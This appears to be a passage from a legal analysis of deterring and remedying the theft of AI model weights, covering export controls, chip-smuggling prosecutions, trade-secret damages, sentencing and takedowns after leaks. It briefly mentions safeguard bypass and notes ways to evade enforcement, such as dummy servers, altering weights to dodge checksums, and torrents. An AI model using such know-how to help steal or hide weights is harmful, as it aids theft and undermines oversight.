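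The government was worried about misuse of the models rather than theft of their weights. A company had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter cited a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models.

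Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce tell a particular exporter that it needs a licence because of a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

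Commerce regularly sends such notices, called "is informed" letters, to chip exporters about particular customers. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Brian Egan called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown was also doubtful about treating remote access to a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised companies that using software over the internet isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access.

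That objection is persuasive for chatbot access but much weaker for stolen weights, because someone who copies the weights to a server in Shanghai has sent the files themselves abroad.

Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June, exempting Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). According to DW, it lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. A customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order, but lifting it may have made the case moot.

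The episode showed that Commerce can impose a control on a named model very quickly. The head of its export bureau told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). But such a letter would be a poor way to deter thieves. These letters are normally private, so a thief may not know about the control. This one also required *Anthropic* to get a licence, so an engineer who stole the weights that June could have argued that the requirement applied only to the company.

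### Which exports need a licence now

Export law still restricts some transfers of model weights after the removal of 4E091. American technology that isn't on the control list can go to most foreign recipients without a licence, but sending nearly anything to certain recipients requires one. The Chinese AI developer Zhipu is on the Entity List, so sending it a private model's weights without a licence would probably be illegal today. So would sending them to a military intelligence agency in China or Russia. The rule on military intelligence agencies focuses on the intelligence branches of armed forces, so it may not cover China's civilian Ministry of State Security.

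Sending weights to a private Chinese start-up that isn't on any restricted-party list would generally not require a licence. An engineer who gave weights to a company like Ding's Zhisuan before the government sanctioned it could have committed trade-secret theft without breaking export law.

Even if the recipient is listed, a defendant could argue that weights aren't "technology" in the legal sense. Commerce's regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use something else, and Mayer Brown notes that the June letter did not specify what the Anthropic models were required for. Prosecutors could answer that nobody can run a model without its weights, and that Commerce itself put weights in a technology category in 2025. Prosecutors would probably win, but no court has ruled on the question.

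A new published rule covering weights would settle the argument and also apply to unlisted start-ups. In 2024 a House committee advanced a bill to make export limits on AI models easier to impose, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *House Foreign Affairs Committee advances bill to facilitate export curbs*, but the bill didn't become law. A broad rule could also require laboratories to get licences for many of their own foreign researchers, as Anthropic found in June.

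### The record on chip smuggling

The Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Smuggling chips and servers is the closest crime to illegally sending weights abroad that has a substantial enforcement record.

| Case | What prosecutors say happened | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tampa, November 2025 | Four people conspired to send Nvidia chips to China, with a property company as the buyer | Prosecutors charged all four |
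| Houston, December 2025 | A network smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips | A businessman named Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; prosecutors charged two others |
| New York, March 2026 | Three people linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to divert about $2.5 billion of servers | One pleaded guilty, one denies the charges, and one is at large in Taiwan |
| Los Angeles area, October 2026 | A company owner smuggled more than $300 million of servers | FBI agents arrested the owner, Greg Lui |

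The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the charges in Tampa, and its *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes those against Lui. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) gives the value in the Houston case, and Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) gives the value in the Super Micro case.

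According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the group avoided detection by showing inspectors dummy servers after sending the real ones to China. A recording captured the broker Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers shortly before a government inspection. Sun later pleaded guilty to four counts and is under home detention. Super Micro isn't a defendant.

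Courts have so far imposed few severe sentences in these cases. Hsu faced up to ten years for smuggling and five for an export violation, and could get less for cooperating, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*. A judge won't sentence Sun until September 2027. Yi-Chi Shih's sentence gives some idea of what to expect. In 2021 a judge in Los Angeles gave Shih, an electrical engineer, 63 months for crimes that included illegally exporting military-grade chips to China, which is more than five times Ding's sentence but about a quarter of the current 20-year maximum.

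The 20-year maximum predates all the alleged smuggling in the table, yet three of the cases together involve nearly $3 billion of equipment. The profits probably explain much of this, since a margin of only 5% on $2.5 billion of servers would give smugglers $125 million to share. The threat of prison may still have deterred other people, and it seems to have pushed the trade towards intermediaries and false paperwork, which make smuggling more expensive.

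The government is also trying to catch more smugglers. According to Miller & Chevalier, Commerce's export bureau received an extra $44 million for enforcement in the 2026 financial year and has asked for another $215 million, which would more than double its enforcement team. Extra inspectors would help less with weights than with servers, which they can count in a warehouse. A copied file has no serial number and doesn't pass through a port.

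### An engineer who uploads weights to a foreign server

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco copies a model's weights to a server in China for a company on the Entity List. If the engineer knows the company's identity and that the transfer is illegal, export law fits the case well. The crime is complete when the files leave the country, even if the company never runs the model. If a broker hides the company's identity, prosecutors will find it much harder to prove wilfulness.

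Whether an upload counts as an export also depends on where the server is. Uploading files to an American cloud account, as Ding did, may not be an export until someone opens them abroad. Under Commerce's rules, storing securely encrypted files abroad generally isn't an export either, unless the sender deliberately stores them in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. An engineer who kept an encrypted copy in Ireland might therefore not break export law until they gave a foreign buyer the key.

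An export conviction could add substantially to the engineer's sentence, because federal guidelines don't base export sentences on the victim's loss as they do theft sentences. For a first offender, the starting range is 63 to 78 months if the export evaded national-security controls and 15 to 21 months for other violations. Lawyers could dispute which range applies to weights that need a licence only because of the recipient. Judges can also sentence below either range.

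For the engineer in the earlier example, with a 5% chance of conviction and a $500,000 loss for each year in prison, the expected prison cost would be:

| Sentence | Expected prison cost |
|---|---|
| Ding's year less a day | $25,000 |
| 15 months for a lesser export violation | $31,000 |
| 63 months for evading national-security controls | $131,000 |

Even the longest of these sentences would outweigh a $2 million bribe only if the chance of conviction reached 76%. The export charge would do little to raise that chance, since juries already convict engineers of trade-secret theft when the evidence is good. The charge could help more when a jury doubts that the thief meant to benefit anyone economically.

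Export law could reduce the detection of thefts if it made victims afraid to report them. The Commerce Department can fine a company up to twice the value of the transaction without proving wilfulness. In February 2026, the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million on that basis. A laboratory that had let foreign staff use controlled weights without a licence might hesitate to call in investigators after a theft. Leniency for companies that report their own violations reduces this problem. The Justice Department declined to prosecute Bosch, a German engineering company, partly because it had done so, though Bosch still paid about $36 million.

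### A hacker who copies weights from abroad

A hacker in Shanghai who copies weights from a server in Virginia also sends them out of the country, even though nobody at the laboratory chose to export them. The separate law on arms exports provides a precedent. Su Bin, who had helped Chinese military hackers, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring to hack computers and to export controlled military data. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

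Export law may cover some thefts that trade-secret law doesn't. American technology generally remains subject to the Commerce Department's export rules after it leaves the United States, so moving weights from a data centre in Frankfurt to one in Shanghai could be an illegal re-export. Prosecutors wouldn't need the act on American soil that § 1837 requires. They would still need to show that the weights required a licence for that recipient and that the hacker knew the transfer was unlawful. Knowing that the break-in was illegal might not be enough.

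None of this helps much without an arrest, and a state hacker who never travels has little reason to fear one. If the hacker did travel, the export charge could be less useful than a hacking charge. Countries usually extradite people only for conduct that is also a crime under their own law, and far more countries punish hacking than breaches of American licensing rules.

The company that receives the weights may have more to fear. If it knew that somebody had exported them illegally, using them would be a separate violation, wherever the company was. The $1 million maximum fine would be trivial for a large AI developer, although judges can impose a larger one based on the gain or loss from the crime. The Commerce Department can also bar a violator from receiving American exports, though that adds little for a company already on the Entity List.

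## Measuring damages for stolen weights

Civil damages, criminal fines and prison terms for stealing weights all depend partly on how much a court thinks the weights were worth. This value is hard to decide when the owner still has a copy and may not have lost any customers. Depending on the method, a court could value the same theft at almost nothing or at the full cost of developing the model.

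### What the owner can claim

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets an owner recover its actual loss, usually the profit on sales that went to the thief. The owner can also recover the thief's gain from the theft, known as unjust enrichment, as long as the court doesn't count the same money twice. The court can instead award a reasonable royalty, roughly what a willing buyer would have paid for a licence to do what the thief did. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add exemplary damages of up to twice the compensation, as well as legal fees.

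A thief can gain by saving money as well as by earning it. A company that steals a finished design doesn't have to pay for the research behind it, a saving courts call avoided cost. A claim for avoided cost would suit an AI developer, which has records of what its model cost but may know nothing about a foreign thief's sales.

Strictly speaking, avoided cost is what the *thief* would have spent. *The Debate Over Avoided Cost Damages in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases* (Smolowe, Cummings and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over health-record software in which the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services had to pay Epic Systems $140 million on this basis. Tata's expert had argued for a reduction of 30–40% because labour was cheaper overseas. A Chinese AI company could make the same argument about salaries, though export controls might have made its chips more expensive than an American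 developer's.

### Counting the failures

Published figures for the cost of a model vary widely, partly because they cover different expenses. The $78 million that RAND cited for GPT-4 covers only training, but developers also pay for experiments, abandoned designs and failed training runs. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler 2026) gives a reported figure of more than $2 billion for developing GPT-5. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, mostly on experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training of released ones.

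Suppose a model cost $1 billion to develop: $250 million for the final training run, $450 million for experiments and failed runs, and $300 million for staff and data. A thief would probably argue that the experiments and failed runs don't count, which would reduce the avoided cost to $550 million. That argument is weak, because an honest rival would also have had failures before it got a model this good.

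But the developer can't claim its whole research budget either. In *Trinseo v. KBR* (2026), a federal appeals court confirmed that owners must tie damages to the particular secrets they prove stolen, according to WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026). The developer therefore couldn't claim the cost of experiments for other products. It also couldn't claim the cost of writing training software that the thief didn't take, unless a rival would have had to write something similar to produce the weights.

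### When the owner keeps its secret and its customers

American appeals courts disagree about whether an owner can claim avoided cost if the theft did it little measurable harm. The restrictive view comes from *Syntel v. TriZetto*, a case about Facets, a program that health insurers use to process claims. Syntel, a former subcontractor, used TriZetto's confidential tools and manuals to upgrade Facets for a large insurer. According to the appeals court's opinion, reproduced in TriZetto's *Appendix* (2023) to a Supreme Court petition, Syntel made a profit of about $824,000 on the job and TriZetto lost $8.5 million in profit. The jury awarded TriZetto $285 million in avoided cost and twice that in punitive damages, but the trial judge reduced the punitive damages to $285 million.

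In 2023 the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, threw out the avoided-cost award. The judges decided that the theft hadn't injured TriZetto beyond its lost profits. Facets was worth more than before the theft, and a permanent injunction had stopped Syntel from using the secrets. The judges thought an avoided-cost award might be appropriate if a thief had built a competing product, destroyed the secret's value or been impossible to stop. A second trial on damages ended in a $70 million judgment for lost profits, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)?*.

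The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected this test in another case against Tata, which had used Computer Sciences Corporation's secrets to develop competing insurance software. In *Computer Sciences Corporation versus Tata Consultancy Services Limited*, Judge Higginson (2025) reasoned that making a thief pay the $1 million it saved only puts it back where honest development would have left it, while without the award it keeps the saving.

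The court upheld $56 million in avoided-cost damages and $112 million in exemplary damages. But it narrowed the injunction, reasoning that Tata shouldn't have to pay for developing the software and also lose the right to use it. The Supreme Court declined to hear Tata's appeal on 15 June 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Allows Circuit Split to Persist, Leaving Intact Avoided-Cost Damages Theory* (2026), so the circuits remain split over avoided-cost damages.

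Other courts have sided with the owner or taken a middle position. The Third Circuit, applying Pennsylvania law, upheld an award against a Chinese company that had obtained a secret report on aircraft windows from the American manufacturer PPG. The company had earned nothing from the report, but the court made it pay $8.8 million in avoided costs, tripled to $26.4 million. IPWatchdog's *Unjust Enrichment Under the DTSA* (2026) explains that in *Motorola v. Hytera*, the Seventh Circuit accepted the Second Circuit's test but found the test met because Hytera had used the secrets to develop a competing product. None of these decisions binds federal courts in California, where a frontier developer would probably sue.

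In the insurance-software case, avoided cost was almost the same as an estimate based on Tata's expected profits, which came to $55 million. In *Syntel*, avoided cost was nearly 350 times the profit that Syntel had made. The Second Circuit objected that such an award is really punishment, which is persuasive in that case. The objection is less persuasive for weights held abroad, because the judges relied on an injunction that had stopped the thief, and a company in Shenzhen could ignore one. A developer might therefore win avoided cost even in New York.

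### One model and three thefts

Suppose someone steals the $1 billion model on the day of its release, a year before an equally good model is free to download. In one version, a foreign rival immediately starts selling access. The developer loses $20 million a month in profit from customers who switch. The rival earns $10 million a month from those customers and another $5 million from people who would never have bought from the developer. A licence to sell access would have cost $10 million a month.

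In another version, a state intelligence service secretly uses the model in a way that a private licence costing $5 million a month would have allowed. In the last version, police recover the only stolen copy before anyone has run it.

| Measure | Rival sells access | State uses it secretly | Thief caught before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's lost profits | $240 million | Nothing | Nothing |
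| Thief's profits not already counted | $60 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Avoided cost, Fifth Circuit view | $1 billion | $1 billion | Probably nothing |
| Avoided cost, Second Circuit view | Up to $1 billion | Uncertain | Nothing |
| Royalty instead | $120 million | $60 million | Nothing |
| Most the developer could win, with exemplary damages | $3 billion | $3 billion | Probably nothing |

The table leaves out the rival's $120 million profit from the developer's former customers because the developer's lost profits already cover those sales. Lost profits and the rival's remaining profits therefore total $300 million. The developer probably couldn't add avoided cost to that, because a rival that had spent the $1 billion would have had its own model and the right to compete for the same customers. The developer would have to choose between the $300 million and the $1 billion, and would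 prefer the $1 billion.

Foreign governments are generally immune from this sort of lawsuit, so the figures for the state matter mainly if the developer can sue a contractor. The figures also leave out any harm the state does with the model, such as hacking hospitals, because these measures compensate the developer and not the public.

A thief caught before using or disclosing the weights would owe little under any measure. The Act provides a royalty only for disclosing or using a secret. The developer might recover the cost of responding to the theft. The developer's best argument for more than that is the PPG decision, but the company in that case had already asked a supplier to make the same window moulds. By contrast, a thief who has never opened the files has hardly avoided the cost of developing a model.

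### How quickly the figures fall

All these amounts would be smaller if the theft happened later in the model's life. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. If the whole cost of reproducing this model fell that fast, the figures for the rival would be:

| Months after release | Lost profits plus the rival's extra profits | Royalty | Avoided cost |
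|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $300 million | $120 million | $1 billion |
| 4 | $200 million | $80 million | $710 million |
| 8 | $100 million | $40 million | $500 million |
| 12 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

The last row assumes that the rival could have downloaded the free model. Avoided cost probably starts to overstate the rival's gain well before the free model is available. If getting a model four months earlier would bring in only $60 million in profit, a sensible rival would wait for the free one rather than spend $500 million.

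Thieves could make a related argument from *ams-OSRAM v. Renesas*, a 2025 patent-court decision about light sensors. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025*, the court measured a thief's head start by when it could have worked out the secret legitimately, even if it actually did so later. An AI company that stole a model might argue that its head start ended when a comparable free model appeared. The developer could reply, if it had proof, that the company had by then used the stolen model to develop a better one.

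### From $452 million to nothing

A would-be thief should also expect the court to reduce a large verdict. Insulet, an American maker of insulin pumps, sued the South Korean company EOFlow for using its secrets to develop a competing pump. The jury awarded $170 million in compensation and $282 million in exemplary damages. The trial judge then banned EOFlow from selling the pump anywhere in the world. Since much of the award covered future sales that the ban would prevent, he reduced it to $59 million, according to Faegre Drinker (2025).

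Insulet lost even that in May 2026. A former Insulet engineer had given EOFlow design files in 2018, but Insulet didn't sue until August 2023. The Act gives an owner three years to sue from when it discovered the theft, or should have discovered it with reasonable care. In *Insulet Corp. v. EOFlow, Co. Ltd* (2026), Judge Dyk wrote for the majority that Insulet had waited too long, because it knew or should have known enough to sue before August 2020. Judge Prost disagreed that Insulet had waited too long.

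An owner can prove theft indirectly by showing that the defendant had access to the secret and made something similar. The majority decided that the same facts can start the three-year limitations period. If an engineer left a frontier laboratory for a foreign company that soon released a suspiciously similar model, the laboratory might have to sue long before it saw the company's weights. The laboratory could argue that the similarity was weak evidence of theft, since the company might have used distillation. Continued use of the weights wouldn't restart the limitations period, because the Act treats continuing misappropriation as a single claim.

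Other large awards have failed on appeal for different reasons. Gatto and Walter's *Can You Keep (an AI) Secret?* describes a verdict of more than $2 billion for the software company Appian against its rival Pegasystems. A Virginia appeals court reversed the verdict, and the case is going back for a new trial.

### From dollars to prison time

In criminal cases, the same valuation affects how long a thief spends in prison. The federal sentencing guidelines, which advise judges without binding them, start a trade-secret thief at level 6 and add levels for the victim's loss. These are the recommended sentences for a first offender before other adjustments, such as extra levels for sending the secret abroad or a reduction for pleading guilty:

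| Loss | Levels added | Recommended sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0–6 months |
| $1 million | 14 | 33–41 months |
| $12 million | 18 | 51–63 months |
| $1 billion | 30 | 188–235 months |

The sentencing guidelines' commentary lets a judge estimate the loss from either the cost of developing the secret or the fall in its value. For a $1 billion model that a state used secretly, the prison sentence could be a few months or more than 15 years, depending on which measure the judge chose. Linwei Ding's lawyers used this uncertainty to argue that Google had lost nothing.

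A longer statutory maximum would also matter mainly when the stolen weights are valued highly. A single count of theft under § 1832 carries at most ten years. The recommended sentence is about half that for a $12 million loss, but well above it for a $1 billion loss. Prosecutors can sometimes seek more than ten years by charging several counts, because each carries its own maximum.

The thresholds became more lenient on 1 November 2026, when the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) took effect. The commission reasoned that a given dollar loss represents less harm than it did in 2015, when the thresholds were last adjusted for inflation. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Inflation as Good News*, a $12 million loss used to add 20 levels. The recommended sentence for that loss was 63–78 months and is now lower. Steptoe's *The Inflation Adjustment 2026 Sentencing Amendments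 Explained* reports that the threshold for the highest tier rose from $550 million to $750 million. A model valued at its full $1 billion cost is still in that tier, but one valued at $600 million no longer is.

The commission considered going further by removing half of the table's 16 tiers but didn't adopt that proposal, according to Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*. Courts generally use the guidelines in force on the day of sentencing, so the new thresholds can also help people who stole before November.

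Restitution can be tiny even when the stolen secret is extremely valuable, because it repays the victim's actual loss and doesn't count the thief's savings. A developer that still has its weights and customers may be able to claim little beyond some expenses. In *Lagos v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that a victim generally can't recover the cost of a private investigation it started on its own. Ding's bill of nearly $190,000 is therefore a poor measure of the value of what he took. Someone who steals model weights could get a long sentence because the model cost $1 billion and still owe the developer less than $1 million in restitution.

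### When a larger award deters

In 1998 the legal scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that if wrongdoers sometimes escape liability, the ones who don't should pay more than the harm they caused. The right multiplier is one divided by the chance of being held liable. If courts hold one thief in five liable, that thief should pay five times the harm. To make theft unprofitable, the calculation can start from the thief's gain instead:

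award needed = thief's gain ÷ chance of being held liable

The rival in the example gains $180 million from a year of sales. This table shows the probability of liability at which each award would cancel that gain. The last column assumes that the rival pays nine years after the theft, discounts at 10% a year and owes no interest.

| Award | Chance needed if paid immediately | Chance needed if paid after nine years |
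|---|---|---|
| $300 million, based on profits | 60% | Impossible |
| $900 million, with full exemplary damages | 20% | 47% |
| $1 billion, based on avoided cost | 18% | 42% |
| $3 billion, with full exemplary damages | 6% | 14% |

On these numbers, an award based on avoided costs would deter the rival more than a tripled profit-based award. A developer worried about foreign competitors should therefore care at least as much about the appeals courts' disagreement over avoided costs as about the limit on exemplary damages.

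Congress could raise that limit, since tripling an award is enough only if thieves expect to be held liable at least a third of the time. If they expect a 5% chance of liability, the multiplier would have to be 20. An award that large would probably conflict with the constitutional guarantee of due process. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. Tata Consultancy Services (2026) asked the Court to consider whether a ratio above one to one can be excessive when the compensation is substantial, but the Court declined to hear the case.

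Very large awards also threaten companies that haven't stolen anything. An AI company that hires a competitor's researcher and then honestly develops a similar model could face a $3 billion claim based on the researcher's earlier access and the similarity of the models. It might settle rather than risk a trial, or stop hiring from competitors. This is a good reason to reserve the highest multipliers for thieves who hid what they did, since they were also the least likely to be caught.

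As with fines, raising an award beyond what courts can collect adds no deterrence. If courts could reach only $200 million of the rival's assets, the theft would be profitable at any chance of liability below 90%.

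## What the law can do after weights have leaked

Damages and prison terms come years after a theft, if at all. A developer that discovers its weights have been stolen needs a faster remedy, and what a court can do depends on where the copies are. One thief may hold the only stolen copy, a rival may be selling access to the model from its own servers, or someone may have posted the weights for anyone to download. The table lists the remedies in roughly the order a victim would use them.

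| Remedy | One thief has the only copy | A rival sells access | The weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving evidence | May identify the thief | May show which model the rival runs | May identify the first person to post them |
| Seizure without notice | Can recover a copy inside the United States | Possible if the rival took part in the theft and keeps the files in the United States | Can't recover other people's downloads |
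| Temporary restraining order | Can forbid copying or selling | Can stop the service for a few weeks | Can stop known posters |
| Demand to a hosting or cloud company | May freeze the thief's account | May cut off a rival that rents American servers | Removes the easiest downloads |
| Long-term injunction | Can make the thief give up the copy | The strongest remedy, if the rival has to obey American courts | Doubtful once the weights are widely available |

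None of these would stop a state service that keeps the weights on its own computers at home.

### Preserving evidence

The developer should first save its access logs before the system deletes them, and record a checksum of the stolen file. A checksum is a short code calculated from the file's contents that can later identify an exact copy. If the thief used an American cloud account, prosecutors can require the provider to keep its existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again. Until it sues and obtains a subpoena or court order, a private company can only ask the provider to keep them, so the developer has good reason to call the FBI early.

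A developer that doesn't know who posted its weights can sue an unnamed defendant and subpoena the hosting site for the poster's account details. Those details may not identify the poster if they used a false name and hid their IP address.

### Seizing the copy

A thief who is warned of a lawsuit has time to hide the files. The U.S. Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings*, part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act, therefore lets a judge send federal officers to seize property without warning, but only in "extraordinary circumstances". The developer must show, among other things, that the person probably stole the secret or conspired to steal it, actually has it, would hide or destroy it if warned, and would evade an ordinary court order. The developer must also describe what the officers should take and, as far as it reasonably can, where to find it.

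The court keeps any seized drive offline and must hold a hearing within seven days, unless the people affected agree to another date. The developer can't take part in the seizure, must post security, and can owe damages if the seizure was wrongful or excessive.

Judges rarely grant ex parte seizure orders. According to Five Minute Law's *Did the federal trade secret statute’s new ex parte seizure remedy*, most federal judges who considered a request thought an ordinary restraining order would be enough. In one of the first cases, a judge in Florida refused a ferry company's request for a seizure order against its former chief executive. An order might be easier to get against an AI engineer. IPWatchdog's *Ex Parte Seizures Five Years After the Enactment* (2021) advises applicants to emphasise a defendant's computer skills, because a skilled person can hide or spread files quickly.

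A quick seizure could matter more to a thief than prison does. The engineer in the earlier example faced an expected penalty of $100,000. A 10% chance that officers recover the only copy before the $2 million sale would reduce the expected gain by $200,000.

Officers need an address to raid a thief, and the thief may have a second copy of the weights. In May 2026, a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from the French AI developer Mistral and threatened to leak them if nobody bought them, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). That theft didn't involve weights, but an anonymous group with stolen weights would be just as hard to raid.

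### Restraining orders

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so, without first notifying the thief if the emergency justifies it. An order issued without notice lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. It can forbid the thief to copy, sell or run the weights, and require the thief to surrender devices and passwords. Anyone who disobeys risks fines or jail for contempt of court. If the developer makes a strong enough case at a hearing, the judge can replace the order with an injunction that lasts until trial.

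These orders bind the defendant and anyone who knowingly helps the defendant break them. An American cloud company that saw an order against a rival developer and kept running the stolen model for that developer could therefore be held in contempt. The order would not bind a stranger who had independently downloaded the weights, and a rival beyond the court's reach could ignore it.

### Takedown requests

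A developer can ask a hosting site to remove its leaked weights without going to court. The quickest way is a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A site can avoid liability for its users' copyright infringement by promptly removing what a valid notice identifies, so it has a strong reason to comply before any dispute is resolved. If the user objects, the site restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

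American copyright law may not cover weights, because it protects original expression by a human author. Engineers choose the architecture and the training data, but an algorithm calculates the weights, and nobody decides what any particular number should be. A developer could argue that its engineers' choices shaped the result, or that weights are part of a computer program, which copyright protects. No American court seems to have settled the question.

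Meta's agent wrote to the code-sharing site GitHub about LLaMA, Meta's language model, without committing to a copyright claim. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) alleged "copyright infringement or improper/unauthorized use" and described Meta as the owner of the copyright "and/or" other exclusive rights. GitHub still removed the material. GitHub warns its users that someone who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice can owe damages. A developer that honestly believes it owns a copyright in its weights is probably safe from that liability.

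Trade-secret law has no equivalent takedown system. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. It makes an exception for intellectual property claims, but Congress specified that the Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't count as an intellectual property law for the purposes of other statutes. A site that refused to remove stolen weights might therefore be immune from a federal trade-secret suit. Most large sites would probably remove them voluntarily, if only to avoid bad publicity.

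### Three leaks

Meta began offering LLaMA to approved researchers on 24 February 2023. A week later, somebody posted the whole package on the anonymous forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a DeepLearning.AI article. The post linked to a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another without a central host. CyberScoop reported that copies spread quickly through several torrents and that somebody asked Meta to add a torrent link to its GitHub page.

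Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice 17 days after the leak. GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories, but the one Meta had named, llama-dl, contained a script for downloading the weights, not the weights themselves. The takedown removed a convenient way to get the weights but left the torrents running. By then, hobbyists were using compressed versions of LLaMA on laptops. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes Meta as standing by its policy of sharing models with researchers. In July 2023, the company released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

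Mistral did little to fight the leak of "miqu", a model that appeared online in late January 2024. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat. On the download page, he suggested that the poster might consider crediting Mistral. Early tests by users suggested that miqu was at least as good as Mistral's best open model in most respects, The Decoder reported. Still, Mistral had far less to lose than a developer whose newest model leaked, since miqu was an old model it had built on Llama 2.

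The most aggressive takedown campaign was over source code, not weights. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. A file in the new release led users to nearly 2,000 source files containing more than 512,000 lines (The Hacker News, 2026). Within hours, copies were all over GitHub (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026).

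Anthropic sent a takedown notice that night. It named one repository and nearly 100 copies, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. But GitHub disabled the entire network of more than 8,100 repositories, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. Many of these were lawful copies of code Anthropic had deliberately published. One developer's repository contained none of the leaked code, only a proposed edit to a public file. Anthropic got the excessive removals reversed, but the leaked code kept spreading. A programmer also used AI to rewrite the assistant in other programming languages so that the information would stay available without risking a takedown, according to Slashdot.

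Frontier weights would spread more slowly than source code because of their size. Over a one-gigabit connection, at two bytes per weight, the largest LLaMA model takes about 17 minutes to download and a trillion-weight model takes almost four and a half hours. The longer download gives the developer slightly more time to get a link removed, and fewer people have the storage and chips to use a copy.

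Disguising weights is easier than rewriting source code. Rounding the numbers or training the model a little further changes the file, so a search for the original file's checksum will miss it. Torrents also have no central host to receive a takedown notice. Pirate Face shares open models by torrent and advertises on its home page, *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, that nobody can take them down.

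### When the weights stop being secret

A trade-secret owner can normally get an injunction against anyone who uses the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was stolen. A rival that bought weights from a suspicious broker is an obvious example. The developer can also notify an innocent buyer by letter, which makes it hard for the buyer to claim ignorance from then on. But this works only while the information is still secret.

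In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), the organisation that controls the Church of Scientology's confidential texts sued Arnaldo Lerma, a former member who had posted some of them online, and The Washington Post, which had quoted from them. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled for the newspaper because the texts had been in an open court file for more than two years and on the internet for about ten days. She thought that the person who first posts a trade secret may be liable, but someone who merely downloads it is not.

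*DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003) was slightly more favorable to trade-secret owners. It concerned DeCSS, a program that used the industry's secret methods to unlock encrypted DVDs. The program appeared online in October 1999, and in December the association sued Andrew Bunner and others who had reposted it. The California Supreme Court majority held that an injunction against publishing a trade secret doesn't necessarily violate free speech. In a concurring opinion, Moreno (2003) stressed how narrow that holding was and agreed that appeal judges must review such injunctions independently.

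In *DVD Copy Control Assn., Inc. v. Bunner* (2004), the California Court of Appeal reversed the injunction against Bunner because the program had probably lost its secrecy before the association sued. According to a case summary by DWW, rapid and wide republication destroyed the secrecy, not the first posting. The judges accepted that a secret could survive an obscure or very brief appearance online.

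That seems the better rule for weights. If a host deletes a link within an hour, hardly anyone will have downloaded several terabytes, and a court could reasonably treat the weights as still secret. It probably couldn't if the weights had been on torrents for a week. A quick takedown can therefore preserve the developer's legal rights even if it misses a few copies.

A criminal case gives some support to the idea that material can keep its legal protection as a secret after it leaks. After part of Microsoft's Windows source code leaked in 2004, William Genovese offered copies for sale online. He argued that the code was no longer secret because other people had already posted it, but his own advertisement had described it as hard to find, which weakened his argument. A federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the charge, and Genovese later went to prison for two years.

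The original thief can still face prison and damages after the weights are published. A rival that bought them before publication is also liable for its earlier use, and a court might bar it from using them until its head start is gone. But a company that downloads the weights after they have spread widely probably isn't liable under trade-secret law. Against that company, the developer would have to rely on the doubtful copyright claim, since a licence like Meta's binds only the people who agreed to it.

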